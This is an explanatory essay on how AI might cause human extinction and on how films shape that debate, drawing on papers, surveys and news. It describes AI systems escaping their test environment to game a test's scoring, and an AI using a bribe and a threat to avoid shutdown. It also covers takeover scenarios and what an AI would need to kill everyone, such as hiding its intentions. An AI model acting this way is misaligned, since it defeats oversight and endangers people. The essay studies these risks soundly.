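*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts possible omnicides, events that kill all or almost all humans, by who intends the killing. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, wrote the paper for people who ask how AI could cause human extinction. They tell one story for each class and present the stories as possibilities to avoid, not forecasts.

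In the story about states, automated mines, farms and factories make countries self-sufficient, so they trade less and prepare more for war. They use fleets of drones to guard their borders, with fixed rules about when to attack. One violation sets off a counterattack that breaks another country's rule, and leaders who try to back down look weak. The drones keep fighting even as the people they defend die.

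In the scenario where an institution kills humanity on purpose, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a lethal disease. It keeps the vaccine for its employees and hopes to bargain for their safety, but the bargaining fails. In the scenario where individuals are responsible, groups who want humanity dead rehearse their attack in simulated worlds until they have fixed every flaw in the plan.

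The last possibility is that an AI kills on purpose. In one scenario, a social media company's AI realises people might switch it off, so it uses a bribe and a veiled threat to get a copy of a more capable AI from another company. Together the two AIs take over the internet and many of the world's robots. People who accept the new rulers fight and win a war against those who don't. The survivors live pleasantly until robots can run the economy without them. The AIs then begin "harvesting the organic biosphere, including humans", as building materials and fuel for new carbon-based AI systems.

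This is the full scenario of a consumed Earth, but the paper covers it in one sentence and doesn't discuss whether living things would be worth harvesting. They would be poor fuel and a small source of carbon compared with coal.

Critch and Tsimerman's classes cover every possible omnicide, because either nobody intends it or somebody does, but the scheme doesn't estimate how likely each class is. It also leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, such as the gentle extinction in *Teens in the Universe*.

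### A famine nobody planned

In the remaining class of scenarios, nobody intends to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman's story begins with businesses letting language models handle their correspondence. Humanoid robots become common assistants, and people make friends with them. Some countries give robots legal rights and later let AI systems hold office.

From 2030, robots take jobs as legal persons and soon do almost everything better than people. They become the main producers, the main consumers and the majority of voters. Landowners then find that covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food. In some regions, pollution rises to levels that poison people but not machines. Some people resort to violence, and the machines kill them "as pests". Most of the others starve within a few years of the world giving up farming.

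The machines deliberately kill people in this story, but Critch and Tsimerman still class it as unintentional because hunger and other side effects cause most of the deaths and would have done so even without riots.

The start of this scenario is already familiar. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that some users began setting up AI agents that year, systems that carry out tasks on their own, which could contact suppliers and negotiate contracts. The later steps are harder to believe, especially the political ones. People would have to give robots the vote while they could still refuse, and then keep letting companies build more robots that could vote.

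There would also have to be demand for the solar panels' power. The world has about 16 million square kilometres of cropland. At 40 watts per square metre, panels covering all of it would produce about 640 terawatts, around thirty times current human energy use. The machine economy's demand would have to double about five times from today's total to need that much, and it could put panels in deserts first. But a famine could begin much earlier, because people with no income can go hungry while there is still plenty of farmland.

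### Losing control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains more fully why people might let something like this happen. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Farmers and baristas supply your coffee because they want to be paid, and you can pay them because somebody wanted your work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even autocrats a reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content.

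AI could remove that dependence. Companies that insist on human supervision lose business to companies that don't. As AI replaces workers, wages make up less of the economy, and governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the process harder to slow. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them.

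This could all happen without any AI plotting or disobeying, so Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it. They also think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on investments or government payments while AI makes a growing share of economic decisions. The growth figures look excellent, so the loss of control is easy to miss. In the more extreme outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though entertainment is cheap and plentiful. They say this outcome "could plausibly lead to human extinction".

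Some experts warn that people could lose their economic and political power to AI, but they don't extend the argument to other species. Wild animals have never had wages or votes, so they already depend on people choosing to leave them some land. If people lost the power to make that choice, a forest would survive only where an economy run by machines had no better use for the land.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the process to a flowchart. AI spreads through the economy, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford what they need to survive. Governments could prevent the last step by giving people money or food, and the paper recommends making sure that people's needs are met. Experts disagree about whether governments would keep doing this for generations after they had stopped needing their citizens.

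*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their power. This is a big assumption, because mass unemployment could bring strikes or bans well before machines could run everything, and a government that still depended on voters would find it hard to ignore those voters. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that a country that banned AI would fall behind countries that didn't, so a ban would have to be international.

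The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers both gradual and sudden loss of control. Its 2025 edition called loss of control passive if people stop supervising AI because they trust it too much or can't keep up, and active if AI systems work to undermine supervision. The 2026 edition, published in February, judged that AI systems at the time were not capable enough to cause a loss of control but were improving at relevant skills, such as working autonomously.

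### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study of whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that his team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. People seemed too adaptable, numerous and spread out. The team then tried to disprove this hypothesis by examining nuclear war, disease and climate change.

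An AI probably couldn't kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they couldn't hit everyone or irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Disease is a plausible extinction threat, but causing extinction this way is harder than it sounds. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population, so an AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

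Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could leave nowhere on Earth for people to live. Of the three scenarios, only this one comes close to leaving the planet barren. Heat that killed people even at the poles would probably kill most other large animals too, though many microbes would survive.

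Vermeer lists four requirements for an AI to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of the physical systems that create the threat. It would have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. Finally, it would have to keep going without people to maintain it, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

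The Sociable, a technology news site, summarised the study as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Vermeer is more cautious about whether AI will one day kill us all, writing that "it is not absurd to say it could".

He also says that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, which seems to rule out Critch and Tsimerman's famine. But his team studied deliberate attacks with three particular tools, not a slow loss of farmland to machines. The requirement that the AI have extinction as its objective is also too strict in general, because Sable would kill everyone by boiling the oceans even if that weren't its goal.

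Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that once people had lost control to an AI, they would probably never get it back, so the AI could take as long as it needed to find the survivors. This answers the point about isolated communities well, but it doesn't explain how an AI would gain such complete control, and most of Vermeer's requirements concern that earlier stage.

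### What the models leave out

The table compares two kinds of story with two kinds of threat model. In the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, a misaligned AI hides its intentions and then acts too quickly for people to stop it. The other threat model, gradual displacement, combines the account by Kulveit and colleagues with Critch and Tsimerman's famine scenario.

| | Robot-war films | *Horizon Zero Dawn* | Sudden takeover | Gradual displacement |
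|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's motive | Fear, hatred or an order taken too literally | Refuelling and multiplying | A goal that people might obstruct | Usually just the work it is doing |
| Means | Missiles and armed robots | Robots that eat living things and copy themselves | Deception and hacking, then weapons or new technology | Cheaper work, then control of land and energy |
| Speed | A surprise attack, then years of war | About fifteen months | Hidden preparation, then a quick end | Years or decades |
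| Visibility | Obvious | Obvious, though leaders lie about the odds | Hidden until too late | In plain view, but looks like prosperity |
| Human institutions | Give AI the weapons, then fight it | A company removes the override and armies buy time | AI outwits them or wins them over | Competition makes them speed it up |
| Fate of people | Many die, but some survive and often win | All die, and an AI later raises new ones | They die or lose power for good | They lose influence and may starve |
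| Fate of other life | Mostly ignored | All of it dies, and an AI later restores it | Rarely discussed, but some accounts have AI consume it | Rarely discussed |

The threat models differ most from the films in how they treat institutions. Governments and armies in a robot war make one terrible mistake and then defend humanity, while in gradual displacement they keep making the same reasonable decision to use the system that works best.

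The last row is the least developed, because most models stop once people are dead or have lost control. Vermeer's team considered only human extinction. Models that go further include Yudkowsky and Soares's book, one ending of *AI 2027* and one of Critch and Tsimerman's five stories. Other researchers don't necessarily expect wildlife to survive. They are mostly trying to persuade governments and companies to prevent human deaths, and discussing the fate of other species would add little to that case.

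Surveys of experts have the same gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer than most to filling it because environmental harm was one of the 24 risks that its 272 experts rated in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Environmental harm was one of five that stayed above 10 per cent even with practical precautions. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, about one person in eight thousand, or $100 billion in losses, so we can't infer from these ratings whether the experts expect AI to end life on Earth.

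### What AI agents did in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. The Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, published by SMARTmania, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main purpose was to find out how the test was scored so that they could outwit it.

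According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in. Other AI developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

These incidents are relevant to an old disagreement about instrumental convergence, over whether real AI systems would pursue any goal hard enough to cause trouble. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and information on somebody else's computers looked useful for that. They had no apparent hatred of people or desire to rule them. However, the test was about cybersecurity, so the agents already had skills and instructions geared towards breaking into computer systems. An AI system helping someone with their accounts might behave very differently.

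Several early steps of a takeover have now happened in real life. AI systems have left the environments people confined them to, entered outside computers without permission and cooperated in large numbers, and their operators did not notice in time.

The later steps have not happened. No public report describes an AI adopting human extinction as a goal or taking control of weapons or essential industries. The agents at OpenAI ran on hardware that people owned and powered, and nobody has built an economy that could keep such hardware running without people.

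Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said that "the risk from present models is low" in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But he puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, because he expects AI systems to become much more capable.

### How likely researchers think it is

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian summary, the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About 10 per cent replied, and the group analysed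 1,580 responses.

The median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high estimates. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave a chance of at least 25 per cent.

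Worry had grown since the previous round, in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 results for the same question as a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 round, found that 68 per cent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

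The question behind the 10 per cent figure covers both human extinction and futures in which everyone survives without power. People often quote the figure as the chance that AI will kill everyone, but the median for extinction alone could be much lower. The end of all life on Earth would be only one form of extinction, so nobody could consistently give it a higher probability than they gave to the whole question. Its median therefore couldn't be above 10 per cent, but how far below it would be is unknown because the survey had no question about it.

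Nine out of ten people invited to take part didn't answer, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. Answers also depend heavily on wording. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they put the date at 2098. The two dates should be close, so small differences between the risk estimates probably don't mean much. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026 by more than a year.

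In a smaller, more recent survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Most respondents, though, thought the main dangers were how people might use AI and how its spread might affect society.

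Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped make modern AI possible, said that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He also admitted that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* in International Business Times. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

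*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures makes no sense because they cover different periods and rest on different assumptions. The people who volunteer them are also not a random sample. Irving spoke in a series of interviews whose producers, as SMARTmania notes, mostly approached their own contacts and ended up with a disproportionate number of safety researchers.

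### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs that lead experts to such different values of "P(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 took part.

Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can simply switch off a badly behaved system. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 51 per cent expected such drives to emerge, and 35 per cent thought people could always turn AI off. While 43 per cent thought people generally overstated catastrophic risks, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about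 them.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated. The link is weak, though, with a correlation of −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. The causation could also run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its risks. Safety researchers were much more worried than the other respondents, but there were only about ten of them, most from a single fellowship programme.

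Field also asked what people considered the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. The paper includes ten selected answers, without figures for how common each view was. The answers contradict each other. One person thought the main misconception was that AI would eventually destroy humans, while another thought the biggest danger was that people dismiss catastrophe as impossible. Others named the belief that people can always turn AI off, or the assumption that the danger comes from rogue AI rather than slow damage to society.

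Only one of the printed answers mentions films. That respondent's top misconception was that AI would become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". Field thinks cartoonish versions of the risk, such as *The Terminator*, may help to explain why experts who take catastrophe seriously know so little of the technical arguments. Respondents weren't asked where they got their ideas, so the survey can't show whether films influenced them.

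## How the images reach news and public debate

Picture editors illustrate news stories about AI with a robot from *The Terminator*, scientists mention films to interest their readers, and campaigners turn written forecasts into videos. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, journalists used films and thought experiments to explain how that might happen.

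### The robot above the headline

*Terminator: Dark Fate* came out in autumn 2019. In BBC News' *Why Terminator*, researchers at Cambridge, Facebook and Amazon worried that the film would mislead people about the real dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio, who later chaired the International AI Safety Report, said he disliked the Terminator films because they didn't match how anyone was building AI systems or would build them in the foreseeable future. He thought superintelligent AI was very far away and might face fundamental obstacles, and said the best systems of the day couldn't even control the body of a mouse.

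Part of the complaint was that outlets had often used stills from the films to illustrate fairly minor advances, according to BBC News. Joanna Bryson, then at the University of Bath, said she skipped over them like adverts, and Neil Lawrence of Cambridge assumed the stories were clickbait. Bryson suggested photographing the cubicles where people develop AI. The BBC's reporter conceded she had a point, then asked readers whether they would have clicked on his story without its photo of a killer robot.

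Other outlets also timed articles to the film's release. In *How close is the 'Dark Fate' predicted for humanity*, Sacks (2019) wrote for NBC News that scientists scoffed at the idea of AI as an existential threat but worried about its military uses. World Economic Forum's *Return of the killer robots* (2019) repeated the BBC's question of whether the film might do for AI what *Jaws* did for sharks. Nothing had happened in AI research that week to prompt these articles, which gave the Terminator more publicity while telling readers not to worry about it.

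Bengio became much more worried about AI after making this complaint. An explainer that TRT World published after the release of ChatGPT quoted him warning that "once we have machines that have a self-preservation goal, we are in trouble". He has since founded LawZero, which National Geographic describes as a nonprofit AI safety organisation. He didn't need to change his mind about the films, since a machine could resist being switched off without having red eyes or a metal skeleton.

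Films can also change what a technical word means to the public. "Singularity" is a term for the point at which machines begin to improve themselves faster than people can follow, but *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that blockbusters had made it synonymous with a war against killer robots. Scholars with more careful theories responded by emphasising that the danger came from indifferent rather than hostile machines.

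### When scientists mention a film

In 2014, while the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, the scientists Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote an article about AI for The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. It begins with the film. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but that this would be a mistake, "and potentially our worst mistake in history".

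Their argument didn't depend on the film. They pointed out that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that machines with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve their own design, though this might happen differently than in the film. Such machines could, for example, outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people couldn't understand. They raised the possibility that AI would be the last big event in human history, but they didn't describe a barren planet.

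The technology press gave the film more weight. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* said that *Transcendence* had certainly "got him thinking". Its headline described a future with Siri in control, whereas the four scientists had mentioned Apple's voice assistant as one of several modest early products of an AI arms race.

Daniel Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that experts and the public both draw on films because of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge a new problem by whatever examples come easily to mind. History has few examples of a technology that threatened to end the world, so people use fictional ones. He cites Ian Hogarth, an investor who compared the development of AI to risky biological research in a *Financial Times* essay but also mentioned *Jurassic Park*. Drezner is surprised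 that people don't mention *The Terminator* more often.

Drezner's explanation is plausible, but it applies to reassuring examples too. Someone who remembers that past panics about machines came to nothing is also relying on what comes easily to mind.

### Turning a forecast into a video

Campaigners also turn forecasts into films. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, has retold the Sable story from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a video about "the AI book that's freaking out national security advisors". On an accompanying page, the organisation explains how the video differs from the original and offers viewers a newsletter, job leads and a reading list that includes critics of the book.

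The page has a section on how realistic the story is, which cites sources for the parts of the plot where AI systems resist being shut down, notice when people are testing them, or scheme against their developers. None of the sources is about the tiny factories or the boiling oceans. People who watch the video without opening the page may not realise that the evidence is strongest for the early steps and doesn't cover the death of the Earth.

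### A warning without a picture

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". EURweb's *AI Researcher Quits Anthropic with Chilling Warning* cites news reports that the post drew more than 100 million views. LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026) connected his warning with recent reports of AI agents escaping from their test environments.

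Coxon predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire power and resources, but in the posts that news outlets quoted, he didn't explain how those systems would kill anyone. His former colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. EURweb stressed that Hubinger's estimate of the risk, more than 10 per cent within a decade, was his own and not Anthropic's. Both men said that current models could not cause extinction. In an interview quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon said the worst they could do was perhaps hack into something and damage infrastructure.

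That left journalists to explain how software might kill eight billion people. NPR presenters discussed their favourite films in *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*. Scripps News carried a report for which CNN asked experts how it might happen. Toby Walsh, the professor who objected that paperclip factories would need planning permission, ranked five scenarios in a commentary for CNA.

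| | Main images | Whose views | Harvested life | Dead Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *Ex Machina*, *2001* | Its own journalists, with a clip of Coxon | People as batteries | No |
| Scripps News | Plague, robots, nuclear weapons | Two researchers who fear extinction and three sceptics | No | Hinted at in one remark |
| CNA | Paperclips, plague, nuclear war, social collapse | Walsh, responding to Coxon and Hubinger | People as paperclips | Implied, since whole planets become paperclips |

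The idea of AI harvesting life came up twice in the three outlets, and both times somebody quickly dismissed it. When NPR's Scott Detrow brought up the human batteries in *The Matrix*, his colleague Geoff Brumfiel said they made no thermodynamic sense and had bothered him ever since the film came out. Walsh included the paperclip maximizer but thought it unlikely. People in these outlets either joked about the idea or argued against it, though three outlets can't represent all the coverage.

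Detrow and Brumfiel used films differently. Detrow said James Cameron had already shown that if people give AI too much power, it takes over and comes to kill them. He was also worried about the growing use of AI in drones in the war in Ukraine. Brumfiel cited *Ex Machina*, in which a robot wins a young developer's trust, escapes and leaves him locked in a building to die. At the end, the audience realises it never knew what she was thinking. This reminded Brumfiel of the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because nobody had told them to and their messages to one another were so strange.

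One way to judge comparisons like these is to ask what evidence remains without the film. Brumfiel still has a real break-in and the agents' messages without *Ex Machina*. If Detrow left out *The Terminator*, the drones would remain, and they are a good reason to worry about automated weapons but poor evidence that AI will seize power.

### Plague, robots and bombs

CNN's reporter put practical questions to people who disagreed. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, could easily imagine a much more intelligent AI tricking someone into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon University professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one piece in the wrong place ruins everything. He added that people can already find chemical weapon designs online, but that laws and controls on supplies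 keep such weapons rare.

Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more concerned about robots that could build power stations and factories, and then more robots. He called them "a new mechanical life form". The reporter noted that Elon Musk, who wants to build such robots, had repeatedly missed his schedule for getting his Optimus robot to consumers.

The articles differ on how many people nuclear weapons could kill. The CNN report in Scripps News describes the weapons as generally understood to be able to kill all humans, while Walsh thinks today's stockpiles might kill half of humanity, mostly through famine. Michael Vermeer's team at RAND also doubted that nuclear war could kill everyone, so CNN's description is probably too strong.

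The articles also include two different lessons from Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, pointed out that somebody had to carry the worm in on a USB stick because nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Walsh used Stuxnet to show that a system can be vulnerable without such a connection. Both are right, because isolation makes an attack harder but an AI might still persuade or trick a person into carrying the stick.

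Soares came closest to describing a dead Earth. He supposed that escaped AIs didn't care about people and had a goal that more computers would help them achieve. By default, he said, they would "transform the world into a configuration that we cannot survive". His book ends the same way, but with boiling oceans. Without that detail, the scenario sounds much less like a film, but it also gives readers very little to check.

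### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected to this. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she said in the CNN report. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it was wrong. For comparison, the reporter cited Musk's plans to send people to Mars in five to seven years, where anyone can ask whether he has a working vehicle or a lander.

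Soares thinks such details are irrelevant. He expects that an AI that could improve itself without human help would find strategies people can't imagine. He is less worried about an AI that takes our nuclear weapons than about one that could start with almost nothing and build its own, or something more advanced. Xing called this kind of argument "handwaving". He thought it was acceptable in casual conversation, but said legislation needed a chain of physical evidence.

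Khlaaf's objection is strong against a prediction of extinction alone. If Hubinger is right that the risk is a little over 10 per cent, people will probably still be alive in ten years, so their survival wouldn't prove him wrong. If they all died, nobody would be left to record that the risk had been real. But people can check some of the steps on the way, such as whether AI systems start to improve themselves without human help and whether robots start to build robot factories.

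A more detailed forecast is easier to test. *AI 2027* gives dates and growth rates, and some of the dates have already had to change. But each added detail makes the whole forecast less likely to come true, and dates and villains make it look more like a film. Critics therefore compare vague warnings of extinction to religion and specific ones to science fiction. People who give these warnings can answer both criticisms by separating the claims they would defend from the details they made up as illustrations.

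People with very different politics make the same objection. Khlaaf's institute criticizes the AI industry. Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI development to go faster, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguments for existential risk lack testable hypotheses. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of how Fridman's guests reason about AI, includes his argument.

### Whether fiction explains the fear

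Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to extract arguments from nearly 500 episodes of Fridman's podcast released between 2018 and 2026. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. They grouped the arguments on each side by the chain of causes the speakers described.

Two optimistic guests argued that fiction and culture had conditioned people to fear AI, a claim Koçak and colleagues recorded but didn't test. Another optimist argued that a runaway AI would need more energy and materials than the Earth contains, which is a weak reason for comfort given how much fusion fuel the oceans hold. Among the pessimists, four guests expected an uprising like those in *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, and three times as many described a misaligned superintelligence whose goals left no place for people.

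The researchers also looked for where optimists and pessimists first disagreed. For existential risk, about two thirds of these disagreements were about causes or predictions, while 19 per cent were about facts and only 11 per cent were about values. This makes it seem less likely that films explain the disagreement. However, Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people gave in public, which may not be why they became worried. A guest could have picked up a fear from a film as a child and found better arguments for it later.

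Some lawyers think policymakers should correct for the influence of fiction. They argue that decades of films about murderous computers have encouraged people to see AI negatively. If a government responded by pausing AI development, the pause might be hard to lift because people tend to prefer the status quo. A licensing system might also hold back innovation.

Films may have made people more afraid of AI without making them too afraid, since people might otherwise have worried too little. A lawmaker who wanted to correct for the influence of *The Terminator* on public opinion would first need an independent estimate of the danger, and could then use that estimate directly without discussing films.

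Others, including Hawking and his co-authors in The Independent, argue that a claim's resemblance to a film is no evidence against it. Some people who worry about AI go further and accept the comparison with *The Terminator*. They argue that AI, like Skynet, may become more powerful than humans and may not share human goals. They fairly summarize what the film gets right, but they leave out the nuclear war and the metal soldiers, which are what most people remember.

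### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been trying to keep films out of arguments about AI for more than twenty years. He opens *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) by complaining that when advanced AI comes up, people mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. He tells them that he tries not to generalise from fictional evidence.

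*Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, defines its title term as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for fiction. It traces the term to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003. Screenwriters choose events that make a good film, so we can't learn from even a hundred films about hostile computers how often computers will be hostile. This problem is more basic than Bostrom's good-story bias because Yudkowsky's point is that the stories were never evidence.

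The warning also applies to people who use films for reassurance. The survivors' victory over Skynet isn't evidence that people would win a war with AI, just as Skynet's attack isn't evidence that AI would start one. The fact that a prediction sounds like *The Terminator* also doesn't show that it is wrong.

Yudkowsky also writes fiction about AI, and at least one reader has accused him of the same fallacy over an argument he presented as a fictional dialogue. Whoever writes a dialogue decides which objections the characters raise and how well they answer them. The Sable story has a similar weakness if readers treat it as evidence for its ending, because Yudkowsky and Soares decided that Sable would win. It is harmless as an illustration of an argument they make elsewhere. A story can suggest a possibility that nobody had considered, as Huw Price hoped science fiction would, but the evidence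 for it has to come from outside the story.

### From imagined futures to laws

Fictional and speculative futures might also influence governments. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) examine sociotechnical imaginaries, visions of how technology will shape society that a group shares and promotes in public. They compare one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Soares leads, warns that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity, either deliberately or as a side effect, and calls for an "off switch" for AI development. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen promises abundance if governments stay out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which is concerned with the harm AI does now, wants communities to be able to refuse systems that hurt them.

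Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each of the three camps treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy, and they think this makes lawmakers consider fewer options. They also observe that Andreessen associates his critics with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. He uses both in his manifesto to discredit warnings about AI.

Their idea of a fixed future is rather broad, since it covers almost any warning that something bad will happen unless people act. They count the Distributed AI Research Institute's text as partly deterministic, even though the institute explicitly rejects the idea that technology's path is inevitable.

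The link to policy is weaker still. Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same way of thinking in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance, and in a 2023 American executive order that used the computing power behind a model as a trigger for regulation. But officials might choose a computing threshold simply because computing power is easy to measure. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they can't explain whether these ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and they suggest interviewing the people involved. Their method can show similarities between a manifesto and a law, but not that one influenced the other. None of their three texts is a novel or a film, so the study also can't show whether fiction had any effect.

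They recommend that governments treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test and learn mainly from harm that AI has already caused. Nuclear regulators, for example, changed their rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They acknowledge that nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone, but reply that most AI failures so far have been observable and have allowed people to improve their systems. The Hugging Face break-in fits this description, since it did limited damage and led to investigations. But an AI that hid its intentions until it was ready, as Sable does, might not cause any smaller accidents to learn from.

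## What surveys show about science fiction and fear of AI

People who warn against drawing lessons from *The Terminator* assume that its viewers draw them. Researchers have mostly tested this by asking people how much science fiction they watch and what they think of AI. They have found little sign that heavy viewers are more hostile to AI than everyone else, but their surveys could easily miss an effect that films have had on almost everybody.

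### How a story might change a belief

In the 1970s, the communication scholar George Gerbner developed cultivation theory, the idea that long exposure to media slowly shifts a person's picture of the real world. Gerbner applied it to television as a whole, and later researchers applied it to single genres. If the theory is right and most AI in science fiction is dangerous, people who watch a lot of science fiction should fear AI more than people who watch none.

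Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. Absorbed viewers have less attention left to question the story's claims, so they find them more persuasive. Under this theory, how absorbed viewers are should matter more than how many hours they watch, so one gripping film could persuade them more than a dozen forgettable ones.

Daniel Drezner explains why people keep mentioning films by the availability heuristic, which can also make an event seem likely because an example comes easily to mind. If the heuristic affects how people judge AI risk, a film can influence people who have never seen it, as long as they know the story from jokes and headlines, and films should matter less once people have their own experience of AI.

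None of these theories implies that science fiction must make people afraid. The genre also has helpful machines, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, and someone who grew up with Data might expect better of AI than someone who grew up with Skynet.

### Comparing viewers with non-viewers

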